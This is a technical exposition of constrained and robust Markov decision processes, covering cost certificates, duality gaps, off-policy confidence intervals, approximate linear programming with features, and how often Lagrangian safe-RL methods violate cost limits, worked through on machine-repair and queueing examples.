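No safe algorithm can improve on the last row by more than logarithmic factors. The second term arises because the learner does not yet know which of two actions is safe. The learner may try them with a total probability of only about ζ₀/ζ, and each try yields information of order ζ², so it needs about 1/(ζ₀ζ) episodes to tell them apart.

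The rewards in this setting may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs must stay fixed. If an adversary also controls the costs, no learner can keep both total regret and total violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes. In that case, Germano and colleagues guarantee only a fraction of the best reward. With ten-step episodes and a slack of 1, the fraction is one eleventh.

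### A cost bound for every model in the set

Once learning stops, the operator needs a proof that the limit holds for every model in the confidence set. A small change to the cost bound function is enough. For a fixed policy, require

W(s) ≥ Σₐ π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ max_P Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ],

where the maximum runs over the allowed transition probabilities for that state and action. Any W that satisfies this also satisfies the ordinary inequality for each model in the set, so it bounds the true cost if the true model is in the set.

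With W(working) = 1.11 and W(broken) = 1.999, the machine's original policy passes for every breakage probability from 0.15 to 0.25, which proves a cost of at most 0.111. If the policy chooses fast with probability 40/91 instead of 50/91, the old values of 0.9 and 1.81 pass again and prove that the cost stays within the limit of 0.09, but the guaranteed reward drops from 1.41 to 1.31. A hundred times as many trials, about 74,000, would narrow the margin around the estimated breakage probability to 0.005 and raise the guaranteed reward to 1.398.

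The checker has to find the worst transition probabilities for each state-action pair. When each probability is only known to lie in an interval, this takes only a sort. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that orders the possible next states by expected cost, then moves probability from the lowest-cost states to the highest-cost ones until each probability reaches the end of its interval.

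The inequality treats each state-action pair separately, as if an adversary could pick the worst transition probabilities for each one. Uncertainty sets with this product structure are called (s, a)-rectangular, and they suit data in which each pair has its own samples. If the uncertainty is linked across pairs, as when one unknown temperature affects every failure rate, the certificate is still sound but may be very loose, because it also covers combinations of probabilities that cannot occur.

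### Where the linear program breaks

The goal in a robust MDP is to find the policy with the best worst-case reward over such a set. The value LP does not carry over directly. For a worst-case cost, requiring W to be at least the maximum over P gives one linear inequality for each P. For a worst-case reward, V must be at least a minimum over P, which only requires the inequality to hold for one P. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that P then becomes an unknown multiplied by the unknown V, so the program is no longer linear.

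The occupancy LP has a similar problem. The same policy has a different occupancy measure in each model, and the action probabilities computed from these measures must agree. For example, the average of the occupancy measures of "always careful" and "always fast" belongs to a policy that chooses fast with probability 0.459 if the breakage probability is 0.2, but 0.449 if it is 0.25. No single memoryless policy produces the average in both models, so the occupancy LP loses the convexity it relied on. Uncertainty about costs alone preserves convexity, since each possible cost function only adds a row to the LP.

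With one objective and rectangular sets, a short certificate can still show that a worst-case target is out of reach. It consists of one model from the set and a V that proves no policy reaches the target in that model. Such a certificate exists because the best worst-case reward is the same whether the policy or the model is chosen first. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, proves this result. The minimax theorem does not apply to the whole problem, so one of the proofs applies it to a single Bellman step at a time.

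Zhong and Ye also found an exact linear program for rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. They encode the successive steps of policy iteration in one large program instead of writing down the robust Bellman inequalities. The machine has only three state-action pairs, but its program would contain 88 copies of the policy evaluation problem. With 10,000 pairs, it would contain about 290,000 copies, so the result is mainly of theoretical use. The construction does not cover cost limits.

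### When duality fails

In a robust constrained MDP, the policy must maximize its worst-case return and meet every cost limit in the worst case. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* why the usual proof of strong duality fails for this problem. That proof combines reward and cost into the single reward r − λc, whose expected return is linear in a single occupancy measure. In the robust problem, the worst-case model for the reward may differ from the worst-case model for the cost, so there is no single occupancy measure to use.

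A small example shows the gap. A robot turns left or right at a first junction. One turn leads to a second junction and earns a reward of 1, and the other ends the run. At the second junction, one turn is safe and the other leads to a hazard. In the first model, left leads to the second junction and is also the safe turn there. In the second model, left and right are swapped at both junctions. The probability of reaching the hazard must be at most ⅛ in either model.

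Let p and q be the probabilities of turning left at the two junctions. Ignoring discounting, the guaranteed reward is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the worst-case hazard is the larger of p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q. The best compliant memoryless policy has p = q = 0.146 and guarantees a reward of 0.146. But the smallest upper bound from any multiplier is 0.25, at λ = 2. A lack of slack does not explain this gap, because always turning left never meets the hazard and so the Slater condition holds.

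Memory can improve an expected total when the model is unknown, although it never can when the model is known. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin and then always turns the same way guarantees a reward of ½ with no hazard. A claim that "no policy" does better is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether policies with memory are included.

*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) attributes the small number of results in this area to the failure of strong duality. Even when duality holds, primal-dual training can get stuck because the reward and cost gradients come from different models and can cancel.

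### The epigraph method

Kitamura and colleagues' 2024 method uses binary search on a target reward, raising the target if some policy can reach it while meeting all the limits in every model, and lowering it otherwise. To test each target, it trains a policy to reduce whichever shortfall is currently largest. Each update uses only the gradient for that requirement in its worst model, rather than adding the gradients for the reward and the limits. On small random problems with five limits, the method quickly found compliant policies in every setting, while multiplier-based methods failed in some.

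The paper also claimed to prove that about 1/ε⁴ robust policy evaluations are enough to come within ε of the best policy, but an erratum at its head now withdraws that result. The proof replaced a minimum over a set with a minimum over the set's convex hull, which can be lower. For example, suppose y is chosen to minimise xy, and an opponent then picks x between −1 and 1 to maximise it. The result is 1 if y must be −1 or 1, but 0 if y can be anywhere in the convex hull, because the hull includes 0.

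The search over targets is sound, but the training step can fail. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give an example with two models and two actions. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so gradient descent that starts there stays nearby. They prove that gradient descent works if each policy has a unique worst-case transition model, or if one action-value function is the worst for every state and action at once.

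Their hardness results go further than the failure of one algorithm. The table sets them beside the other recent results.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Worst-case value of a given deterministic policy, rectangular convex sets | Polynomial time |
| Best policy for one objective, rectangular sets, γ fixed | Strongly polynomial |
| The same with γ as part of the input | At least as hard as parity games |
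| Best policy for a finite list of complete models | NP-hard, even approximately |
| Whether any policy meets several limits, rectangular sets | NP-hard |

The first and third rows come from *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026). Parity games are two-player games on graphs, and in October 2026 Zhong and Ye still described finding a polynomial algorithm for them as an open problem. Asadi and colleagues proved the result in the second row for intervals of equal width around each estimate, and Zhong and Ye extended it to several other shapes. Their exact linear program takes strongly polynomial time to build and, together with the general algorithm for linear programs that OpenAI released in November, settles the second row for every rectangular set described by linear inequalities.

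The last row matters most for certificates. Checking that a given policy meets its robust limits is easy, with one W per limit, but proving that no memoryless policy can meet them can be hard. When the model is known, Farkas' lemma guarantees a short proof whenever no policy can meet the limits. In the robust case, short proofs for every instance would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. An operator can still try ordinary certificates on individual models from the set. If no policy meets the limits in one of those models, none meets the robust limits, but failing to find such a model doesn't show that some policy can meet them.

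### Intervals from logged data

Sometimes the operator has only records of past behaviour and wants to bound the cost of one new policy without building a model, a task called off-policy evaluation. Older methods weight each recorded run by the new policy's action probability divided by the old policy's, multiplied over all steps. If that ratio is 2 at each of twenty steps, the run gets a weight of about a million, and a few runs dominate the estimate.

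*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) starts from the occupancy LP for the new policy. It expresses each occupancy as a ratio τ(s, a) times the share of the state-action pair (s, a) in the data. The expected cost is then the average of τc over the records, and the flow constraints also become averages. Each record needs one ratio instead of a product of many ratios.

CoinDICE computes an interval by varying the weight of each record. It considers all reweightings within a small statistical distance of equal weights and finds the lowest and highest values that the LP can take. This requires solving two optimisation problems, whereas the bootstrap, a common alternative, requires solving one for each of many resampled datasets. The permitted distance comes from a chi-squared distribution and shrinks as 1/n for n records. With this choice of distance, the probability that a 95% interval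 contains the true value approaches 95% as n grows. Dai and colleagues also give results for finite samples.

The asymptotic guarantee assumes that the records are independent and that the optimisation problem has a unique solution, though the method can extend to long runs in which the influence of past states fades quickly. Using features in place of individual states adds an approximation error, which the interval doesn't include unless someone adds it. Representing τ with a neural network raises further questions.

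The data must also cover what the new policy does. If the machine always ran in careful mode, the logs contain no information about breakdowns in fast mode, and computing τ(fast) would require dividing by zero. The cost of the 50/91 policy could then be anything from 0 to 0.331. If the logs contain fast mode in 1% of steps, coverage is technically complete, but collecting 740 trials of fast mode takes 74,000 steps, and each fast record counts about fifty times.

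### What a 95% guarantee promises

The 95% means that if many operators collected data in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true expected cost. It does not mean that 95% of runs stay within the limit, since the claim is about an expected cost.

Testing more policies also raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose twenty policies all exceed the limit, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. A training algorithm that searches for policies with a low upper bound favors these lucky errors. The operator can address this by evaluating the final policy on data not used to choose it, or by using a confidence set for the whole model. If that set contains the true model, every robust certificate based on it is valid, no matter how many policies the operator tried.

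The same property means that errors are shared. If an operator certifies a hundred identical machines from one dataset, all hundred certificates are valid when the set contains the true breakage probability, and all hundred may be wrong when it does not. The operator should therefore not expect about five to be wrong. If wear changes the breakage probability after the data are collected, the 95% no longer applies to any of the machines.

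## What goes wrong when states are described by a few features?

A model can be exactly right and still be too large to use, like that of the fifty machines with one repair crew. The usual remedy is to write the value function as a weighted sum of K chosen functions of the state, called features:

V(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ_K φ_K(s).

A feature might be the number of broken machines, or the constant 1. When V is a weighted sum of K features, the value LP has K unknowns, the weights θ, but its inequalities stay the same. Any V that satisfies all of them is still an upper bound on every policy's return, though it may be too loose to be useful. For the same reason, cost bound functions still give valid bounds on cost.

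Using a few features causes a worse problem in the occupancy LP. This LP has one equation for each unknown of the value LP, so K weighted sums of the flow constraints replace the original constraints. The k-th sum weights the constraint for state s by φ_k(s). Having fewer equations allows more solutions, and some of these are not the occupancy measure of any policy.

### One feature on the machine

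Suppose the only feature for the single machine is the constant 1, so both states have the same value v. The inequality for fast becomes v ≥ 2 + 0.9v, and the other two are weaker. The smallest solution is v = 20, so the normalised reward is at most 2. The true optimum is 1.695, so the bound is valid but loose.

In the occupancy LP, the two flow constraints collapse into their sum,

x(careful) + x(fast) + x(repair) = 1.

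The best solution is x(fast) = 1, with a reported reward of 2 and cost of 0, as if the machine could run fast forever without breaking. Adding the limit x(repair) ≤ 0.09 changes nothing, because the solution already satisfies it. But the policy derived from this x is "always fast", which has a true cost of 0.153.

A constant cost bound function has to satisfy w ≥ 1 + 0.9w because of the repair action, so the smallest possible value is W = 10. This proves only that the normalised cost is at most 1, which the operator already knew. If the operator relies on x instead, they will deploy a policy that exceeds the limit by 69%.

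### The flow residual

The error in the reported cost has an exact formula. Take any x ≥ 0, let m(s) = Σₐ x(s, a), and let π be the policy read from x. Define the flow residual as

ρ(s) = m(s) − (1 − γ) μ(s) − γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

the amount by which the time x assigns to s exceeds the flow into s. Let W_π(s) be the policy's true cost-to-go, its expected discounted cost from s onwards. It satisfies

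W_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W_π(s′) ].

Multiplying by m(s), summing over states and collecting the terms in W_π gives

Σ c x = Σₛ W_π(s) [ m(s) − γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) ].

The bracket equals (1 − γ)μ(s) + ρ(s), and (1 − γ) Σ μ W_π is the true normalised cost. Therefore

reported cost − true cost = Σₛ ρ(s) W_π(s).

For x(fast) = 1, the residual is 0.18 in the working state and −0.18 in the broken state. The cost-to-go of "always fast" is 1.525 from the working state and 2.373 from the broken state, so the formula correctly gives 0.18 × (1.525 − 2.373) = −0.153.

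If step costs lie between 0 and 1, no cost-to-go exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the error is at most Σ|ρ|/(1 − γ). For the machine, this bound is 3.6, which is too loose to be useful. A sharper bound uses the relaxed flow constraints, which require Σ φ_k ρ = 0 for every feature. We can therefore subtract any combination of features from W_π without changing the sum, so the error is at most Σ|ρ| times the worst-case error of the best fit to W_π. For the machine, the best constant fit to the values 1.525 and 2.373 has a worst-case error of 0.424, so the bound is 0.36 × 0.424 = 0.153, which equals the true error. The reported cost is reliable when the features fit the policy's own cost-to-go well, but we don't know that function until we evaluate the policy.

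### Fifty machines and two numbers

With well-chosen features, a bound can be both valid and useful. Suppose each step of the fifty-machine problem costs the share of machines that are broken, and the crew always repairs a broken machine if there is one. Try W = w₀ + w₁k, where k is the number of broken machines. For positive w₁, the worst case is that all working machines run fast. A fifth of them then break on average, so the checker tests

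- k = 0: w₀ ≥ 0.9 (w₀ + 10w₁)
- k from 1 to 50: w₀ + w₁k ≥ k/50 + 0.9 [ w₀ + w₁(0.8k + 9) ].

The values w₀ = 6.05 and w₁ = 0.0672 pass all 51 tests, so if every machine starts out working, no policy can have more than 60.5% of the machines broken, averaged over discounted time. Running every machine fast gives 58.5%, so the bound is within 2 percentage points of the true maximum.

Unlike the earlier reduction to 51 states, this proof extends to machines with different failure rates. Each machine gets its own weight, and W is w₀ plus the weights of the broken machines. The slack in each inequality is then a sum with one term per machine, plus a term for the machine under repair. For each possible machine under repair, the checker can find the worst case by picking the worst condition and mode for every other machine separately. About 2,500 small comparisons cover all the states and actions.

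### The approximate linear program

In 1985, Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed restricting the value LP to features. There was almost no theory about the quality of the answers until *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (de Farias and Van Roy, 2003) proved error bounds. The paper minimises costs, so its feasible functions are lower bounds, but the argument is the same for rewards.

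Their simplest bound needs the constant 1 among the features. Suppose some combination of features is within ε of V* in every state. It violates the Bellman inequalities by at most (1 + γ)ε, so adding (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) to every value makes them all hold. The result is within

ε + (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) = 2ε/(1 − γ)

of V* everywhere. The program's own solution has an average gap no larger than this, where the average uses the state weights in the objective. With γ = 0.99, the program may thus lose a factor of 200 compared with the best fit.

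A good fit in every state is too much to ask of a large problem. In a queue, the largest errors tend to be at lengths that the system almost never reaches. De Farias and Van Roy therefore divide the error in each state by a Lyapunov function Λ. This is a positive combination of features, large in undesirable states, for which γ times the expected next Λ is at most βΛ(s) under every action, with β below 1. (In other words, Λ is a cost bound function for the cost (1 − β)Λ.) The average gap is then at most

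2/(1 − β) × (average of Λ) × (smallest possible value of max |V* − V|/Λ).

For an uncontrolled queue whose cost is the square of its length, with the features 1 and length squared, this bound does not depend on the buffer size, whereas the simpler bound grows in proportion to it.

### Choosing the state weights

In the exact value LP, any positive weights on the states lead to V*. With features, the weights determine where V is close to V*. De Farias and Van Roy tested this on a queue with room for 49,999 jobs, where a controller picks one of four service rates and faster service costs more. They described the value function by a cubic polynomial in the queue length, with four unknown coefficients. Weights that fell by 10% with each extra job gave a policy with an average cost of 2.92, compared with 2.72 for the optimal discounted policy. Weights that fell by only 0.1% per job gave 4.82,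 because the LP fitted the coefficients to long queues that a good policy avoids.

This follows from a theorem about the controller that always takes the action that looks best according to V. If V satisfies the inequalities, the controller's normalised reward falls short of the optimum by at most the average of V − V*, weighted by the time the controller spends in each state. The ideal weights therefore depend on the policy the program will produce. De Farias and Van Roy suggest guessing them from the structure of the problem, or solving the program repeatedly and updating them.

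Choosing the weights is easier for certification because a cost limit concerns only the expected total cost from the starting distribution μ. Using μ as the weights therefore directly minimises the bound the operator wants to prove. Poor weights can make the bound looser, but it still holds.

### Sampling the inequalities

The approximate program has few unknowns but still has one inequality per state-action pair. De Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, draw a random sample of the inequalities and ignore the rest. They prove that with

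(4/ε) ( K ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ) )

samples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ: every choice of weights that satisfies the sampled inequalities violates at most a share ε of all of them, measured by the sampling distribution. The number of states does not appear. For the fifty machines with 51 unknowns, about 146,000 samples are enough for ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, out of at least 7 × 10²³ inequalities.

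A proof needs all of the inequalities. If we leave out the inequalities for just one state of the identical machines, the one in which all machines work, the smallest w₀ becomes 5.786, with w₁ = 1/14. This would mean that at most 57.9% of the machines can be broken on average, which is false because running everything fast gives 58.5%. Fewer than one in 600 million state-action pairs involve the missing state, so a uniform sample would almost certainly miss it. The usual shift restores a valid bound of 64.3%, but it requires finding the largest violation first.

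A sample that follows the system's behaviour would have included this state, because every run starts there. De Farias and Van Roy likewise assume samples from a distribution based on the states an optimal policy visits when they show that sampling hardly worsens the average gap. That distribution is unknown in advance, which they call a major weakness. The number of samples needed also grows with the number of actions per state, and there are 2⁵⁰ actions when all the machines work. They suggest choosing the action in stages, here one machine at a time, which leaves two options per stage but makes the state larger.

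Too few inequalities can also leave the program without a minimum. If the sample contains only states with 1 to 28 broken machines and all the others running fast, w₁ can fall without limit, and w₀ can fall with it. The 2004 method prevents this by restricting the weights to a bounded set that must contain the true solution. *Data-driven optimal control via linear programming* (2023) instead derives conditions on the dataset and the objective that keep the solution finite.

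The sampled program can still find good policies. In the 2003 experiments, it beat the best of three rules of thumb on two networks of queues. The costs are average numbers of waiting jobs over 50 million simulated steps:

| Network | States sampled | Sampled program | Best rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four queues | 40,000 | 33.4 | 45.0 |
| Eight queues | 5,000 | 136.7 | 153.8 |

In the eight-queue network, the fullest state in the sample had 235 jobs, while the simulation reached 649. The linear program included inequalities only for sampled states, so the evidence for the policy's cost comes from the simulation. De Farias and Van Roy also point out that their theorem about lost performance requires V to be a true bound, which sampling does not guarantee.

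Other methods give up the bound by design. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2009) lets V violate the inequalities up to a set limit, which often gives a better fit to V*. The resulting V may suggest a better policy, but it can't serve as a certificate unless it is corrected to satisfy the inequalities.

### Restricting the occupancy measure instead

Features can also describe x, and the roles then reverse. Suppose the machine's x must be a multiple of the occupancy measure of "always careful". The only feasible point is that measure, so the reported reward of 1 and cost of 0 are that policy's true values. The dual now has a single inequality, the average of the Bellman inequalities weighted by that measure, and V(working) = 10 satisfies it. If this V gave a valid bound, no policy could earn more than 1, but some do.

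With more general features, often no combination satisfies the flow constraints at all. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek (2014), in *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems*, therefore turn the constraints into penalties. For long-run average cost, they minimise

c·x + H ( total of the negative entries + Σ|ρ(s)| ),

where H is a penalty weight. Each step of their method samples one state-action pair and one state, then adjusts the feature weights to reduce an estimate of this sum. The policy comes from x after setting negative entries to zero.

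Their guarantee compares the result with the other policies that the features can describe. After about 1/ε⁴ steps, the policy's true cost is at most

(cost of the policy for θ) + (violation of θ)/ε + ε

for every permitted θ, ignoring constants. For ε = 0.01 this is 100 million steps, however many states there are. The result assumes that every policy settles quickly into its long-run behaviour, and the constants depend on having sampling distributions that suit the features. A follow-up by Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019), *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual*, tries a range of penalty weights and replaces the violation term with the square root of the violation. It also covers discounted costs without the settling assumption, but there the guarantee multiplies the violation by at least 6/(1 − γ), or 600 for γ = 0.99.

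Unlike the 2003 bounds, these guarantees are informative even when no combination of features comes close to V*. But they only guarantee a policy about as good as the best one available, which may still exceed the operator's limit.

The method provides an estimate of the total violation, and the residual formula turns that into a statistical bound on the true cost, but a tight bound requires many samples. With γ = 0.99, knowing the cost to within 0.01 requires knowing Σ|ρ| to within 0.0001. If each sample contributes a number between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 184 million samples at 95% confidence. Simulating the policy requires far fewer. If each run stops with probability 0.01 after every step, the expected cost of its last step is the normalised cost. Averaging that last-step cost over about 18,400 runs, or 1.8 million steps in all, gives the same accuracy.

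The most useful features for x are the occupancy measures of existing policies, which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues recommend as a starting point for improvement. Any weighted average of these is also a valid occupancy measure. In their queueing experiment, two simple heuristic policies and a few simple features were enough for good performance. An operator who has measured the reward and constraint cost of fifty policies can find the best compliant mixture by solving a linear program with fifty unknowns, then draw one policy from the mixture at the start of each run. The limit then holds only on average over the draws, so an individual policy may exceed it.

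### Barriers and projections

Two methods from 2026 change how the linear program is solved. In *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, Lee, Yang and Park (2026) replace the inequalities with a log barrier, a term −η ln(slack) that grows without limit as the slack approaches zero. This makes the problem unconstrained, so gradient descent can solve it. They prove upper and lower bounds on the error that are proportional to η, and fast convergence when there are few enough states to list.

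They use values for state-action pairs, but the idea is easier to see with V. As long as every slack stays positive, V is a true bound, even if the descent stops early. Setting x(s, a) = η/slack gives a candidate occupancy measure, and the gradient with respect to V(s) is −ρ(s). The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the residual ρ is also zero and x belongs to a real policy. Each product of x and slack equals η, so by the complementary slackness identity, the gap between the bound and the policy's reward is η times the number of inequalities, or 3η for the machine.

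With features, V remains a true bound, but the gradient with respect to θ contains only the weighted sums Σ φ_k ρ. These can all be zero while ρ is not, and then the machine's false x reappears. Lee and colleagues also used the barrier to train neural networks, where it generally matched a standard method and did clearly better on some tasks. There the barrier covers only sampled transitions, so, as with constraint sampling, the constraints can be violated at transitions that weren't sampled.

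In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict an MDP's rewards and transitions, aiming for good plans rather than accurate predictions. Training requires solving the occupancy LP many times, so they make it smaller by describing x with one set of features and replacing the flow constraints with weighted sums based on another. Neither the bound nor the occupancy measure is then reliable by itself.

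They also found that an x computed from predicted transitions can score higher on the true reward than any real occupancy measure, which pulls the training towards wrong predictions. For the full program, they correct this by adding penalties for violating the true flow constraints, and prove that the true parameters then minimise the training loss. To smooth the training, they solve several versions of the program, each of which replaces the flow constraints with a smaller number of random combinations of them. Each version must still require x to have the correct total, since otherwise the program may have no maximum.

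On CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, using 90 features gave an average loss of about 3 relative to the best policy. The earlier approach, which differentiates the Bellman conditions, had a loss of 10 and took 7.5 times as long to train. Predicting first and planning afterwards had a loss of 45. These figures measure how well the policies actually performed, which is the right test for planning, but the tasks had no cost limits.

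### Linear MDPs

The guarantees return if the features describe the model itself. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and costs have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_k φ_k(s, a) ν_k(s′) and c(s, a) = Σ_k φ_k(s, a) w_k.

The features now depend on the action too. The next state depends on the current state and action only through K numbers. Substituting into the definition of a policy's cost-to-go shows that the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy is

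Σ_k φ_k(s, a) [ w_k + γ Σₛ′ ν_k(s′) W_π(s′) ].

This is exactly a weighted sum of the features for every policy. The features also introduce no error into the flow constraints, because the flow into each state depends on the occupancy measure x only through the K totals Σ φ_k x.

If the features are non-negative, a certificate for a policy needs only K numbers u_k. Let W(s) be the average of Σ_k φ_k(s, a) u_k over the policy's actions, and require

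u_k ≥ w_k + γ Σₛ′ ν_k(s′) W(s′) for each k.

Multiplying by φ_k(s, a) and adding over k gives the cost inequality for every state and action. The checker tests K inequalities, but it needs a way to compute the sum over next states in each one.

Learning is also possible without listing the states. Lin and colleagues, whose method for concave objectives appeared earlier, first assume a bilinear MDP, in which ν_k(s′) is itself a combination of known features of the next state. Collecting new runs for every policy update takes about 1/ε⁴ runs to come within ε of the best objective. Reusing old runs reduces this to about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and an error that depends on the class of policies. The 1/ε² rate also holds for linear MDPs, where the functions ν_k are unknown. The learner stores estimates only for next states it has seen,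 so its memory use grows with the amount of data, not the number of states.

All of this depends on an assumption that is hard to confirm. With a known model, one can look for functions ν_k that reproduce the transition probabilities, but that means checking every state-action pair, which the features were supposed to avoid. With data, one can pick a function of the next state, such as W, and predict it from the features by linear regression. If the errors on new data don't average to zero within some group of states and actions, the assumption is false. Passing the test for many groups makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

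A linear form that is only approximately correct still gives a valid bound if the size of its error is known. If it misplaces at most a share e of the probability for every state and action, and the costs are exact, the bound from the previous section adds γe(max W − min W) to the certified cost. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and max W − min W = 10, this adds 0.099, which is more than the machine's limit of 0.09.

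Describing the fifty machines as a linear MDP would take about 10¹⁵ features. When every working machine runs carefully, the crew's repair leads to one particular next state with certainty. Almost every state can be that next state, and each one needs a separate feature. Yet a certificate using only two numbers proved a bound within two percentage points of the true value, because it needed only a single function W that satisfied the inequalities, and the structure of the problem let the checker test them all.

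## Does training a neural network preserve the guarantee?

With fixed features, V is linear in its weights, so the approximate program is still a linear program. A neural network learns its own features, so three things the earlier proofs relied on no longer hold.

The problem is not convex in the network's parameters, so averaging the weights of two compliant networks can produce a network that breaks the limit, and training can stop at a local optimum.

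Training also no longer finds the exact best policy for a given multiplier. Deriving an upper bound on reward from a multiplier λ requires the best achievable value of r − λc, but a trained policy gives only its own value. If training on the machine with λ = 0 gets stuck at "always careful", the resulting value of 1 could be mistaken for an upper bound on what compliant policies can earn, although one of them earns 1.41.

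Training reduces errors on average over sampled states, while a proof needs the inequalities to hold in every state. Among a million states, an average violation of one millionth could come from a violation of 1 in a single state. With γ = 0.99, the shift that restores a valid bound would then add 100 to every value. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 100 anyway, so the repaired bound is useless.

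### The zero-duality-gap theorem

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* provides the main theoretical support for training with multipliers. It proves that if rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds, the smallest upper bound obtainable from a multiplier equals the highest reward a policy can earn while satisfying the constraints. The theorem covers continuous states and actions, where the occupancy LP has infinitely many unknowns.

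The proof shows that the best reward F(d) is a concave function of the limit d. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits, d₁ and d₂, gives the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's cost is at most the average of the two limits, and its reward is the average of F(d₁) and F(d₂). The best reward at the average limit is therefore at least that high, as concavity requires.

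A concave function has a straight line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. The line is the upper bound, and its slope is the optimal multiplier. The Slater condition ensures that the line isn't vertical. For the machine, F(d) = 1 + (41/9)d until the limit d reaches 0.153, and F then stays at 1.695. At d = 0.09 the line has slope 41/9 and height 1.41, as before.

A second theorem extends this to policies with a limited number of parameters. Suppose that for every policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ε of it, meaning that the differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε in each state. These small differences can compound over time, but the occupancy measures still differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. On the normalised scale, the network's dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

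(R + ΛB) ε/(1 − γ),

where R and B are the largest sizes of a reward and a cost, and Λ is the optimal multiplier for a limit tightened by Bε/(1 − γ). For the machine with ε = 0.001, this comes to 0.066. With ε = 0.01, the tightened limit would be 0.09 − 0.1, which no policy can meet, so the bound gives no information.

The network's dual value can be lower than the true optimum, so it is no longer an upper bound on the return of every compliant policy, only on the returns of those that the network can represent.

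The paper also acknowledges that most policy networks don't satisfy its assumption. These networks usually output the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. This matters under a cost limit, because the best policy may have to mix two quite different actions. If a robot should drive at 1 metre per second half the time and at 3 the other half, a normal distribution centred on 2 will mostly produce speeds that the best policy never uses.

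A third theorem allows for imperfect training. If the learner always comes within δ of the best combined reward, dual descent brings the dual value to within δ of its target, plus terms for the step size and the stopping accuracy. But measuring δ requires knowing the best combined reward, which imperfect training does not find.

The paper's experiment uses a grid small enough for that best value to be found exactly. An agent can reach its goal by a short route over an unsafe bridge or a longer route over a safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with probability 99%. When a shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. Grouping grid cells, so that the policy had to treat them alike, widened the gap, and with very coarse groups the agent could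 not learn the task.

The theorem also needs a single transition model, as the earlier example with two junctions showed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another small example, in which a transition probability lies in an interval and the gap disappears when the interval shrinks to a point.

### A zero gap with a policy that breaks the limit

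Even when the gap is zero, the theorem describes the best value, but the operator needs to know the cost of one trained policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer places, and it earns 1 for each step in the middle. From an outer place it can stay or return to the middle, and from the middle it must go to one of the outer places. If it chooses between its two options with a fair coin, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

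The optimal multipliers are both 1. Every step is then worth 1, so all policies tie, including one that stays in one outer place and never visits the other. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the middle every second step, so it spends only half its time in the outer places instead of the required two thirds. If either is above 1, the agent stays permanently in the outer place with the higher multiplier. The duality gap is zero in this problem, yet no choice of multipliers reliably produces a compliant policy.

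Stopping dual descent at an arbitrary round can leave the operator with a policy that violates the constraints, so the controller keeps updating its multipliers while the system operates.

### How often do trained policies exceed their limits?

PPO-Lagrangian, the standard deep method, is the primal-dual loop described earlier with PPO as the policy learner. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that the cost tends to swing above and below the limit because the multiplier responds to accumulated past excess, so it reacts late and then overshoots. The paper's PID version also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes oscillation and frequent violations in both versions.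 Its controller for the multiplier reduces violations by up to 74%, but a relative reduction doesn't show whether a policy meets its limit.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO-Lagrangian with the PID version on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. They tested each task at two cost limits, which gave 16 settings, and ran each setting ten times with different random seeds. Over the last 5% of training, the mean cost was above the limit in 4 of the 16 settings for PPO-Lagrangian and in 7 for the PID version.

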